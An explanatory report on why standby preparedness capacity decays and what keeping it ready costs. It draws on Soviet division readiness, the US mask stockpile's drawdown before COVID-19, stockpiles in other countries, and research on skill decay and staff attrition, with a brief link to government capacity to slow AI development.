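# Why preparedness capacity decays when it sits unused, and what it costs to keep it ready

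## What standby capacity is and how its readiness is measured

In January 1982 the Soviet army had 210 divisions, 25 of which were sets of stored equipment with no permanent staff. The CIA's *The Readiness of Soviet Ground Forces* (1982) estimated that the best-staffed divisions could be available for combat in about a day and a half, while the unstaffed ones would need more than 40 days.

Those 25 divisions are an example of standby capacity: people, supplies, equipment, legal powers and plans that a government keeps for an emergency and does not need in ordinary times. Vaccine stockpiles and dormant inspection agencies are other examples. The 40 days are the divisions' readiness time, the time from an order to act until the capacity does its job to a stated standard. Capacity atrophies when its readiness time grows or it becomes able to do less while it sits unused. Sometimes a capacity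 lapses altogether and its owner has to rebuild it once the need appears. This rebuilding is called reconstitution.

A readiness time needs a stated standard, because the same division could be ready in 11 days or in six weeks depending on how much training is required. The CIA thought the Soviets could mobilise all 210 divisions within 11 days if they were willing to send many of them out untrained. Twenty divisions mobilised that way for an invasion of Iran would have had the fighting power of seven or eight good ones, and another 20 to 30 days of training could have doubled it.

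The question now arises for artificial intelligence because some proposals would have governments build in advance the means to slow AI development and use them only if necessary. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that states need to know well before a crisis who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and judged that most of the 13 could not be used in time without active preparation.

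### Ready for what, when, and with which parts

Much of the careful thinking about readiness comes from the study of armed forces. In *Military Readiness* (1995), the political scientist Richard Betts organised the subject around three questions: ready for what, ready when, and which parts have to be ready.

"For what" refers to the task. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, the army strategist Daniel Sukman gives the example of the American force that went to Iraq in the early 2000s. It was ill prepared for counterinsurgency, and the army had to quickly rewrite its doctrine and training.

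When capacity must be ready depends on how much warning a government expects. A government that expects months of notice can save money by keeping most of its capacity at a low level of readiness. This is how the United States could stop exploding nuclear weapons in 1992 and plan to resume, if it ever had to, on a timetable of months or years. Speed alone, however, is weak evidence of readiness. Task Force Smith, an early American unit in the Korean War, was ready to leave Japan but, by Sukman's account, was not capable of combat when it left.

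The question planners most easily skip is which parts of a force need to be ready. According to The Strategy Bridge, an armoured brigade in perfect condition is a waste of money if no ships or aircraft can move it within 90 days. A commander also can't add up the readiness of small units to get the readiness of a large one, because every platoon and company in a brigade may have trained well without the whole brigade ever training together.

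The difference between having a capacity and having it ready to act underlies all three questions. Betts called a force operationally ready if it could fight more or less now. Structural readiness is a looser standard. *'Just in Case' versus 'Just in Time'* (Galvin 2023), a paper for the US Army War College, describes a brigade that is short of people and equipment but still counts as structurally ready if the army can fill it, train it and deliver it by the date in the war plan. Its readiness time must be no longer than the time between the decision to act and the moment of need. But the recruiters, depots and transport units that would fill the brigade must be ready too, and many of them are reservists or contractors who would have to mobilise first.

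The two kinds of readiness compete for the same budget. Galvin imagines an army that needs ten brigades for its war plans and has fifteen. It can pay to keep ten fully ready, or keep those ten 80 percent ready, deployable in 30 days, and spend the difference on new equipment for the other five. The better choice depends on how likely a war is soon and how much planners trust that forecast.

Writers in this field use terms inconsistently. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) uses "structural" to mean the size and composition of existing forces, and "mobilisation readiness", which it describes as "the readiness to get ready", to mean a country's ability to create new ones. Galvin's usage is more useful for standby capacity of any kind because it turns the question into one about time.

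### What decays, and how

Six parts of a standby capacity can decay, each at its own rate: supplies, equipment, skills, staff, legal authority and budget. Test kits have an expiry date, while staff leave a few at a time. A legal power can stay intact for twenty years and then end the day its statute expires, and a single vote can eliminate a budget.

Four different processes do the damage, and they call for different cures.

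The most familiar kind of decay is physical. Seals harden, batteries die, and the elastic on stored masks breaks down, which worsened the mask shortages of 2020.

Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, defines organisational forgetting as the unintended loss of knowledge or practices that an organisation had acquired. It can happen suddenly, through a reorganisation, or gradually, as when staff keep following a rule after everyone has forgotten why it exists. Broekema expects the problem to be greatest where an organisation must retain a lesson for a long time without using it, which is the normal condition of standby capacity. Some forgetting is harmless, since lessons go out of date. Broekema reserves "amnesia" for the serious condition in which an organisation repeatedly fails to retain knowledge it depends on.

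People who leave for other jobs take their knowledge with them, which can look like forgetting from outside. Some people are also much harder to replace than others. In a 1783 letter to Congress, quoted by Harrison, George Washington wrote that a well-regulated militia could supply good infantry fairly quickly, but that nobody could raise able engineers and expert artillerymen "in a day".

Obsolescence is the loss of usefulness that occurs when a threat changes but the capacity to deal with it does not. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and as Mengesha and colleagues recount, the preparations did not anticipate the spread by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19. An auditor counting boxes and reading plans in 2019 could have found everything in place. Heino and Huotari (2022), in *How considering memory as an analogy to preparedness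 reveals its weaknesses*, argue that reliance on past disasters can even hinder preparation, because planners fit a new threat into an old category and respond to the category. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so it is more useful as a warning than as evidence of how often this happens.

Distinguishing between these problems saves money because each needs a different remedy. Fresh supplies don't restore a lost skill, and a pay rise that retains a specialist doesn't fix a plan that addresses the wrong disease.

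Readiness can decline through use as well as idleness. The Strategy Bridge notes that a large field exercise leaves a brigade with better-trained soldiers but with vehicles in worse condition. If the brigade packs its vehicles away so they are ready to ship, its soldiers cannot train on them.

### Calculating readiness time

Suppose a capacity has n parts, which would take t₁, …, tₙ days to restore. If people can work on all the parts at once, the readiness time T is the largest of these numbers, max(t₁, …, tₙ). If each part has to wait for the one before it, T is their sum, t₁ + … + tₙ.

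Most real cases are a mixture. For example, a government might mothball an agency that inspects chemical plants and later order it back to work. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | What must come first | Days to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Budget: release of funds | Nothing | 10 |
| Staff: recall of former inspectors | Funds | 30 |
| Equipment: repair of instruments | Funds | 50 |
| Supplies: new test kits | Funds | 20 |
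| Skills: refresher training | Staff and instruments | 25 |
| Legal authority: a renewed right to enter plants | Nothing | 40 |

The agency needs 85 days to be ready again, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The inspectors cannot train until they have working instruments, and nobody will repair the instruments until the funds arrive, so that chain takes 10 days for funding, 50 for repair and 25 for training. The chain through staff recall takes 10 + 30 + 25 = 65 days. The test kits arrive by day 30, and the legal power is in place by day 40. Assuming that all the steps run in parallel would give an estimate of 50 days, which is too low, and assuming that they all run in sequence would give 175, which is too high.

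Recalling inspectors faster would save no time. Shortening repairs from 50 days to 30 would cut the total to 65 days. Spending more to speed up repairs beyond that would not reduce the total further, because staff recall would then take as long as the repairs.

The same calculation applies to atrophy. The legal delay could grow from 40 days to 85 without increasing readiness time. But if the statute expires and the legislature needs 120 days to pass a new one, readiness time rises to 120 days, however well the instruments have been maintained. If the government had been counting on 90 days' warning, it has lost its structural readiness because of a legal delay that had seemed short enough for years.

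Legal authority does fail in this way. In the 1980s the US Army built some divisions with two full-time brigades and a third from the reserves. When it sent the 24th Infantry Division to the Gulf in 1990, legal and political difficulties over calling up reserves kept the division's third brigade, from the Georgia National Guard, at home. A full-time brigade from Fort Benning went in its place. Galvin concludes that the scheme's designers had assumed a structural readiness that never existed.

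Soviet forces prepared mostly in sequential steps. The CIA calculated preparation time by adding up the time needed to alert a force, mobilise it, train it, move it and complete its final preparations. Adding these times makes sense because a division needs soldiers before it can train.

Official readiness scores capture little of this. The US Army rates each unit from 1 (best) to 4 on people, equipment on hand, equipment condition and training, and usually takes the worst of the four as the overall grade. This works fairly well when shortfalls can be fixed at the same time, but poorly when they must be fixed one after another, because a unit with four middling marks may then need longer than a unit with one bad mark. The cut-offs are also crude. Betts complained that a unit with 90 percent of its people got the same top mark as a full one, while a unit with 89 percent dropped a grade.

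Such scores mostly count inputs, which generally do not correlate with what forces can do, according to earlier work by Harrison that Galvin cites. Harrison now argues that no single score can describe a country's ability to mobilise, because its economy, workforce, industry or political will could each be the bottleneck. Scores also depend on honest reporting. Commanders in the Soviet interior often inflated or falsified theirs, according to the CIA.

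### From full staffing to a plan on paper

A government chooses how far to let a capacity's readiness fall. The Soviet army used six levels of readiness at once, which illustrate the options well.

| Posture | Share of wartime staff present in peacetime | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | About 100% | 40 |
| Reduced strength I | 70–85% | 22 |
| Reduced strength II | 55–70% | 20 |
| High-strength cadre (a large skeleton staff) | 25–40% | 51 |
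| Low-strength cadre (a small skeleton staff) | 5–25% | 52 |
| Mobilisation base (equipment only) | None | 25 |

The CIA estimated that full-strength divisions could leave their garrisons in 36 to 60 hours, reduced-strength divisions in two to four days, and skeleton and equipment-only divisions in three and a half to nine days. The differences in training time were much larger. Reduced-strength divisions needed up to five days of training to meet the minimum standard for an offensive, while skeleton and equipment-only divisions needed 19 to 33 days. Filling an empty division with reservists was quick, but they had rarely trained with the same unit twice, and turning them into a unit that could fight took most of the time.

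The army's skeleton staffs were mainly headquarters personnel, drivers and mechanics, the people a division needs before anyone else can be useful. Divisions with fewer staff were also worse equipped, and the emptiest had older weapons and too few of them.

Even fully staffed units were not constantly ready. Twice a year, new conscripts, about a fifth of the army's manpower, replaced those going home, and proficiency fell for roughly a month. Keeping units ready for immediate departure also exhausts their people and wears out their equipment. An army can rotate its units, so that each takes a turn at high readiness and then recovers, or it can assign them permanently to readiness tiers, as the United States did in the Cold War. Galvin reports that critics of fixed tiers say the units at the bottom become wholly dysfunctional and cost far more to restore to readiness.

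The least ready form of standby capacity is only a plan, and perhaps a list of names. George Washington asked for a peacetime army of 2,631 regulars, with national standards for the militia and arsenals to supply it. In June 1784 Congress authorised 80 soldiers. According to Harrison, the United States spent most of the next century and a half cutting its forces deeply after each war and rebuilding them for the next, which makes its history the longest available record of reconstitution. Equipment was usually the bottleneck. After the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, conscription multiplied the army about tenfold within months, but American industry made only 10 percent of the artillery and tanks that American forces used in the war, and 20 percent of the aircraft. American troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until the summer of 1918. The government had two decades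 to plan before the next war, but some recruits still trained with sticks in place of guns.

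## Pandemic stockpiles that were drawn down before COVID-19

In December 2019 the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's emergency medical reserve, held 12.6 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles. It had started buying them thirteen years earlier and had acquired 104 million. The stockpile also contains vaccines, antidotes, antibiotics and ventilators, and is meant to resupply states and cities when their own stores run out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) managed it until October 2018, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) moved it to the department's preparedness office (ASPR).

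The American mask stockpile ran down before COVID-19, as did reserves in France, Britain, Canada and California. Supplies ought to be the easiest part of a standby capacity to maintain, because they are easy to count and, unlike staff, don't leave.

### From 104 million respirators to 12.6 million

Fear of bird flu led the US government to stockpile masks. The Bush administration published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005, and emergency money followed. CIDRAP News (2006) reported that HHS would spend $162 million on 100 million N95 respirators, 50 million surgical masks, 6,000 ventilators, and face shields, gowns and gloves. Surgical masks are looser and cheaper than N95s, and hospitals put them on sick patients to limit what they spread. The government ultimately bought 104 million respirators and 52 million surgical masks, according to *Personal Protective Equipment Supply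 Chain* (2017), by Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, including Greg Burel, then the stockpile's director.

The pandemic that began in April 2009 was a different influenza, H1N1, but the masks were still adequate for it. Hospitals ordered so many respirators that suppliers fell two to three years behind. CDC sent the states 75 percent of its N95s and 25 percent of its surgical masks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Influenza Pandemic* (2011) that the stockpile's deployment had met its goal.

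Advice to refill the national mask stockpile came quickly. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from March 2020, reports that the International Safety Equipment Association called for "immediate action" in mid-2009. The association represents mask manufacturers, so officials had some reason to discount its advice, but they had less reason to discount the same recommendation in a federally funded 2010 report from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO).

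Money to replace the N95s was available then. Congress had provided more than $6 billion for the H1N1 response, and GAO found $1.98 billion of it left over in 2011. HHS planned to use the remainder for longer-term projects such as faster vaccine production. The 2006 package cost $162 million, so an N95 cannot have cost more than $1.62. At that price, replacing the 78 million that CDC had released would have cost at most $126 million, about 6 percent of the leftover funds.

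HHS bought some masks, though far fewer than were released. The claim that nobody restocked at all, which circulated widely in 2020, therefore goes too far. Congress required the stockpile to spend part of the 2009 funding on medical supplies, and provided more money for protective equipment during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) reports that, according to ASPR officials, most of the protective equipment in the stockpile before COVID-19 dated from the H1N1 response.

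After the emergency money ran out, funding for masks had to come from an annual budget of about $600 million that also covered the stockpile's other needs. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the HHS inspector general, describes how managers divided that budget. They first set aside money for fixed costs such as staff, utilities and security. They used the rest to maintain existing stock and to buy items that the law required, an interagency committee of experts recommended or another HHS office had already contracted for.

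The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines that have little or no commercial market. BARDA makes the first purchase, and the stockpile then stores the product and replaces it when it expires. Each product that BARDA brought to completion added a permanent cost to the stockpile's budget rather than its own. HHS estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022 to take over the newly developed products and maintain its existing inventory, but Congress gave it $845 million.

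Between fiscal years 2015 and 2021, HHS committed $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief funds. GAO calculated that about three-quarters of this went to products against anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1 percent, to masks and other protective equipment. In the five years before the pandemic, HHS made no purchase of protective equipment for the stockpile larger than $1 million.

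The U.S. federal stockpile shipped about 90 percent of its inventory relevant to COVID-19 in three rounds between March 11 and March 24, 2020. The Associated Press article *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* (Biesecker, 2020) reported that HHS confirmed on April 8 that it was sending out the last of its protective equipment. HHS OIG judged the distribution effective. The staff, shipping plans and tracking system all worked, so the stockpile's readiness time had held up well, even though it had very little to send.

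### Which masks the published figures count

In accounts of this episode, the number of masks released in 2009 ranges from 78 million to 100 million, and the number left in 2020 ranges from 12 million to 43 million. Counting respirators and surgical masks separately removes most of the disagreement.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 104 million | N95s in the purchase that began in 2006 | Patel and colleagues |
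| 78 million | N95s released in the H1N1 pandemic, at 75% of 104 million | Calculated from Patel and colleagues |
| 85 million | N95s released, in the Washington Post's account | The Press Democrat |
| About 100 million | N95s and surgical masks released, together | Patel and colleagues |
| 12.6 million | N95s on hand in December 2019 | GAO |
| 30.8 million | Surgical masks on hand in December 2019 | GAO |
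| 43.4 million | The two previous rows added together | Calculated from GAO |
| 5 million | Expired N95s, which HHS counted separately in March 2020 | The Press Democrat |

A quarter of the 52 million surgical masks (13 million) plus the 78 million respirators makes 91 million, which the CDC paper rounds to about 100 million products. News stories later applied the rounded figure to the N95 shortage. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*, for instance, gives 100 million as the number of masks the government should have replaced.

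The Post's figure of 85 million would match CDC's 75 percent if the stockpile had held about 113 million respirators when the pandemic began, a little more than the 2006 purchase. It can't be checked against the department's history of its deployments, ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, because the 2009 entry covers antiviral drugs and field hospital beds but gives no number for masks. The CDC figures are the best available, since they come from the people who ran the stockpile.

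GAO's inventory provides the figure to use for early 2020. An official who cited roughly 40 million masks was counting both kinds. Robert Kadlec, the head of ASPR, told a Senate committee in March 2020 that the stockpile held 35 million N95s, but health officials corrected the figure to about a third of that.

Some of the released respirators were never used. When their emergency authorisation ended in June 2010, the FDA suggested that the CDC tell states they could keep leftover units of approved models. Some of the 2006 federal stock therefore stayed unused in state and hospital storerooms.

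The American stockpile released 78 million of its 104 million N95s during the pandemic and did not replace them, which left 26 million. Ten years later it held 12.6 million usable N95s and about 5 million expired ones, most of them from later purchases. Most of the 26 million were therefore gone, presumably because they had expired.

### What it costs to keep masks in date

Because masks degrade in storage, a stockpile of fixed size needs a steady supply of new ones. If a government wants to hold S masks, and each lasts L years, it must replace

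R = S / L

masks a year. For 100 million masks that last five years, R is 20 million. At the 2006 ceiling of $1.62 each, the replacements would cost no more than $32.4 million a year, which is 5.4 percent of a $600 million budget. The true price was lower, because the $162 million also paid for ventilators and everything else on the list.

Storage adds to this. GAO reports that in recent years about a third of the stockpile's spending went on warehouses, transport, staff and other non-product costs. If overheads made up the same share of spending on masks, 100 million masks would cost around $49 million a year, or 8 percent of the budget. Masks are bulky for their price, so the real share of overheads may well have been higher.

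The formula assumes that a fifth of the masks expire each year, but HHS bought most of its respirators in one burst. A stock bought that way needs no replacements for several years. Then all of it expires at about the same time, and replacing it costs up to $162 million, more than a quarter of a year's budget. HHS began buying in 2006, so the bill came due from about 2011, just as the emergency money ran out. Buying 20 million masks a year would have been a routine expense that was much easier to defend.

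Rearranged as S = R × L, the formula also gives the stock that a given rate of buying can support. A government that buys one million masks a year, each with a five-year shelf life, will end up with five million, however many it started with.

Extending the shelf life, L, is the cheapest way to reduce replacement costs. If the same masks were good for ten years, annual replacement would drop to 10 million. For some drugs, the Food and Drug Administration tests whether old batches are still effective and extends the expiration dates of those that are. Many American stockpiles have kept respirators for five to ten years. Reusable respirators reduce the need for replacement further. According to *As 2009 pandemic flu stockpiles expire hospitals face sticker shock*, hospitals whose H1N1 stocks were expiring began to buy reusable models from industry after they saw what new disposable ones would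 cost.

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that American health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe influenza pandemic. The stockpile's original 104 million N95s would have met 3 to 6 percent of that need, and the 12.6 million left in 2019 less than 1 percent. Routine American production was about 1.5 billion a year, so a full stockpile equalled about 25 days of normal output. It could have supplied hospitals for the first weeks while factories expanded, but not for the whole pandemic.

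### The case for putting rare drugs first

Burel defended the stockpile's priorities before a Senate committee in June 2020. The expert committee had advised that, without more money, the stockpile should not buy products such as masks, which were normally available commercially, and should favor those that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency.

The value of holding an item in reserve depends on how likely the emergency is, how much harm the item would prevent, and how likely it is that the government could not obtain it at the time. The government would almost certainly be unable to obtain anthrax vaccine in an emergency, because no pharmacy stocks it and the US government is the manufacturer's main customer. If the government stops buying, the production line may close, and reopening it could take far longer than an anthrax attack would allow. The stockpile's 2016 review named five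 products to buy partly to keep their factories running. HHS spent $1.7 billion on four of them over seven years, more than a third of its total spending on stockpile products.

The planners assumed they could probably get extra masks in an emergency, since a country that makes or imports more than a billion respirators a year can usually find a few million more. This was sensible for an anthrax attack or a hurricane, because distributors can move supplies from the rest of the country to the affected city.

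The assumption was a poor one for a pandemic, which raises demand everywhere at once and keeps it high for months, and evidence against it already existed. Patel and colleagues, including Burel, made this point in a 2017 paper and warned that foreign governments might stop exports or take over factories to supply their own people. They could cite the order backlog of 2009 and the events of 2014, when a handful of Ebola patients in the United States led hospitals to order 10 to 200 times the normal quantity of some products. A federal exercise in August 2019 pointed to the same weakness, but ASPR didn't issue its findings until January 2020, too late to act on them.

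Hospitals and manufacturers had also removed the slack that the planners were counting on, by keeping minimal inventories and relying on just-in-time deliveries, which saves money in a normal year. States and hospitals with little in store were relying on the federal stockpile, which itself depended on the market. HHS OIG found that in 2020 some hospitals resorted to buying protective equipment from paint stores, car body shops and beauty salons.

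Criticism of the stockpile's managers should still take into account that full mask stocks would have met only a small part of the need, and that buying them would have taken money from other important uses. The stockpile was short of its recommended quantities for most products, including drugs. In 2015 planners proposed cutting its holdings of anthrax vaccine and antibiotics to stay within budget. We can't judge whether the vaccine was worth having from the fact that no anthrax attack followed.

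Ranking the drugs first was reasonable, but spending so little on masks is hard to defend. The case for anthrax vaccine did not imply that masks should get almost nothing. A full stock of masks would have cost roughly a twentieth of the annual budget, excluding storage, and would have given hospitals eight times as many respirators in March 2020. A stock half that size would have cost half as much and still quadrupled the supply.

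The expert committee that could have reconsidered such choices did not meet from 2018 to 2020, while ASPR reorganised itself, and the last annual review of the stockpile before the pandemic covered the 2016 inventory. This lapse probably didn't cause the mask shortage, because a committee that met on schedule might well have repeated the advice of the 2016 review. That review recommended products for anthrax, smallpox, plague, nerve agents, radiation and influenza, and the government's list of planned contracts did not specifically mention protective equipment.

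The stockpile also held no swabs or other testing supplies when COVID-19 arrived, a gap that more money for masks would not have filled. Planners had set no requirement for diagnostic tests because they expected an influenza that doctors could recognise by its symptoms, but people could spread the new virus before they felt ill.

### France, Britain, Canada and California

France had the largest reserve of masks, which it built up to well over a billion in the 2000s. In 2007 it created an agency, EPRUS, to manage its emergency health supplies. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for stocking the higher-grade respirators known in Europe as FFP2. The state's own stock of FFP2 respirators then ran down to zero.

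A French Senate commission of inquiry, which reported in December 2020, found that the state still had around 700 million surgical masks in 2017. Tests in 2018 showed that most of the old ones no longer met the standard, but the health ministry ordered replacements for only a fraction of them. About 117 million masks remained at the start of 2020.

By then EPRUS no longer existed. The government had merged it in 2016 into a general public health agency, Santé publique France, and critics blamed the merger for the loss. The merger was probably not the main cause, because the decision that emptied the respirator stock came three years earlier, though an agency with many duties might press less hard for its warehouses than one with a single duty. The stock shrank because France's masks expired and ministers chose not to replace most of them.

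Britain's large stockpile for an influenza pandemic also had a problem with expiry. Channel 4 News reported in May 2020 that nearly 80 percent of the stockpile's respirators had expired by the end of January. Officials had tested some of the older stock and put later dates on it. Relabelled stock can be safe, but a nurse who finds an older date under a sticker has little reason to believe that. The National Audit Office found in November 2020 that the stockpile could not meet the demand from COVID-19. It would have fallen short even with every item in date, because it was planned around influenza and lacked gowns.

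In 2019, shortly before COVID-19, Canada's federal public health agency closed a warehouse in Regina and discarded about two million N95 masks, which it had bought in 2009 and kept past their five-year limit. It was defensible to discard expired masks, but a failure not to have ordered new ones in the years before. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2021 that internal audits had identified problems with the management of the federal stockpile since at least 2010, and that the agency had not resolved them. The Office of the Auditor General published a second audit, *Public Health Emergency Stockpile*, in October 2026.

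California undid a large investment for a small saving. In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration began to spend more than $200 million on emergency medical supplies, including thousands of ventilators and three 200-bed mobile hospitals. The state also bought 50 million N95 respirators. Occupational Health & Safety's *CDPH Delivering Millions of N95 Respirators* (2009) reported that the state had given 7.3 million of them to 27 counties by late November, during the H1N1 pandemic, and was prepared to distribute up to half of the 50 million.

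A hospital stored in a warehouse needs its ventilators serviced, its expired drugs replaced, and people who can set it up. In 2011, facing a large deficit, California Governor Jerry Brown's administration stopped funding this upkeep, which the Los Angeles Times later put at no more than $5.8 million a year, less than 3 percent of the original outlay. The state dismantled the programme and gave equipment away. Many of the N95 masks stayed in storage, and in 2020 the state released about 21 million expired ones.

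The American federal stockpile and California's both supplied masks in the 2009 pandemic, as intended, but the federal one was never properly refilled. France, Britain and Canada lost masks mainly because they expired, and California lost its mobile hospitals to a budget cut. Expiry is the least excusable of these causes, because a government can predict the month it will happen when it signs the purchase contract. But each government had bought its supplies during a period of alarm, and had to fund replacements from ordinary budgets after the alarm had faded.

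### The American stockpile since the pandemic

The United States refilled its stockpile during the COVID-19 pandemic, with HHS committing $6.1 billion in relief money to supplies in 2020 and 2021. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, about fifty times as many as in December 2019 and more than twice the official goal of 300 million, even as the government was giving away up to 400 million to the public.

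If respirators last five years, maintaining a stock of 626 million means buying 125 million new ones a year. At the old ceiling price of $1.62 each, that would cost up to $203 million a year, almost a quarter of the stockpile's regular appropriation for 2022. Maintaining the official goal of 300 million would take 60 million a year and cost up to $97 million. Mask prices have changed since 2006, so these are only rough estimates.

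The stockpile had about 19,000 ventilators before the pandemic and 158,000 in February 2022, and each one needs servicing once or twice a year. ASPR expected a five-year contract for storing and maintaining them to cost $111 million annually. One official told GAO that only two people in one branch of the stockpile were experts in protective equipment. The relief money paid for the goods but did not create a permanent budget for looking after them.

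Federal policy has since moved back towards the old division of labour. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (September 2026) describes a mission that again gives priority to specialised products, many of which are not readily available from commercial suppliers. States are increasingly responsible for ordinary supplies. Following an executive order of March 2025, the department set up a scheme to help states, cities, tribes and territories store their own protective equipment and other commercially available goods. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes the scheme, which offers expert advice, planning tools and help with exercises.

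This is an improvement on the years before 2020, when the federal government relied on the market to supply masks and few others had stored any. Local stocks are also closer to the hospitals that need them. But states need money as well as advice to replace expired masks. In comments to a Senate committee during the pandemic, ASTHO said states would need reliable funding for storage, security, climate control and replenishment, as well as for the first purchase. California had one of the best state reserves in the country and gave it up to save a few million dollars a year. States also can't borrow from each other when they all face the same emergency, so the federal reserve would still have to cover the shortfall in a pandemic. In 2024 GAO found that states had been unsure how to request federal supplies, and from whom, during both COVID-19 and the mpox outbreak.

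ASPR has repaired some of what had lapsed. The expert committee's senior leaders now meet regularly, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026). The department has also begun to store drug ingredients so that American factories could make common medicines if imports stopped. The first went into a new federal reserve at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). In an earlier attempt, officials had planned to stockpile 25 such ingredients in 2020, but they had cancelled the effort by March 2022, after a change of administration.

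The HHS inspector general made six recommendations in 2023, and a public database of such audits lists at least two as still open. One is that ASPR should account for the risk of foreign suppliers and just-in-time inventories when it decides what to buy each year. The other is that it should write a strategic plan defining the stockpile's purpose.

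## How skills fade and specialists leave when an agency has no work

A government can replace expired masks faster than it can recover the ability to run an inspection or call up an army. The loss of such an ability is also harder to notice, because the offices and job titles may all still be there.

An agency without work loses ability because individuals forget what they learned, people leave, and teams lose the habit of working together. Any of these can happen without the others.

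### What people forget

Psychologists measure skill decay by training people on a task, leaving them without practice for a while, and testing them again. They express the drop in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary among people who have just finished training. An average performer whose score drops by one standard deviation would do worse than about five-sixths of the newly trained group.

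For many years the standard source was a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, led by the psychologist Winfred Arthur. It combined 178 results and found an average drop of 0.95 standard deviations. Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, using studies from the same period but including only physical tasks, not tests of factual recall.

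| Time without practice | Arthur's 1998 analysis, all skills | Tatel's replication, accuracy on physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | −1.01 | −0.13 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | −0.75 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | −0.66 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | −0.18 |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 | −1.12 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | −2.51 |

Both columns show a large loss after six months, but neither falls smoothly, and the figures for long gaps are based on little evidence. Arthur's analysis included three results for gaps of more than a year, and Tatel's included seven. The odd −0.18 in the right-hand column comes from two results. Researchers have studied long gaps the least, even though these matter most for standby capacity, which may sit idle for a decade.

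The newest meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), grew out of Tatel's dissertation and is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous instead of sorting studies into bins. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when it measured speed. The faster loss of accuracy is a problem for an inspectorate, where a wrong reading usually matters more than a slow one.

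On these figures, an annual refresher comes too late for work that demands accuracy, because the average person has lost more than half the benefit of training by then. An agency willing to lose half the benefit would need a refresher about every six months. It would need one about every three months to lose no more than a quarter, assuming the loss is steady.

These intervals are a rough guide, because they average over very different tasks and many of the people in such studies had only recently learned the skill. Someone with twenty years' practice would probably keep it longer. The rates also describe physical tasks, whereas an official who reads company records or hears appeals relies more on judgement and factual knowledge. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that definitive answers about how much skill survives disuse "remain elusive". Some individual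 results are still worrying. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

### What teams forget

Researchers have studied skill decay much less in teams than in individuals. Arthur, Naber and colleagues searched for work published between 2012 and mid-2024 and found 67 papers on individuals and three on teams (*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, 2024).

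They then ran an experiment with 81 students in 27 teams of three. The students learned a computer simulation of a rescue after an oil-rig explosion. In team missions, one student directed the rig workers, another the helicopters and another the boats. In solo missions, each student ran all three at once. They trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later.

Solo scores fell from 141 to 86, out of a possible 600. The drop in team scores depended on what members did first when they returned. Teams that went straight into a team mission scored 45 percent less than before the break, down from 207 to 114. When each member first ran a solo mission of at most ten minutes, the team's score fell by only 15 percent, from 234 to 199. Practising as a team had no comparable benefit for solo scores, presumably because each student had done only a third of the task.

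An agency returning to work should therefore refresh each person's skills before putting people back into teams. The evidence for this is thin, since only ten teams went straight into a team mission and all the participants were students playing a game. Recovery was quick in either case. By the end of a two-hour session, average solo and team scores were both higher than before the break.

A real agency would have a harder time than the three people in the experiment, who all came back, because some of its original team would have left after several idle years.

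### Who is still there after ten years

If a fraction a of the staff leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the fraction remaining after t years is

S = (1 − a)^t

An agency that loses 10 percent of its staff a year, a rate that would not alarm most managers, has about 35 percent (0.9^10) of its original staff after ten years. At 5 percent a year it keeps about 60 percent, and at 20 percent it keeps about 11 percent. An agency that competes with private employers for specialists, as an AI regulator would, should plan for the higher rates.

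Teams break up much faster than the total number of staff falls. If each person has a 35 percent chance of still being there after ten years, and people leave independently of one another, the chance that all three members of a team remain is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 4 percent.

Hiring keeps the headcount up but does not bring back the experience. If an agency replaces everyone who leaves, it will still be fully staffed ten years after it last did the job, but about 65 percent of its staff will have arrived since then. They can learn from the other 35 percent if those people have the time and means to teach, but after twenty years only 12 percent of the original staff will remain.

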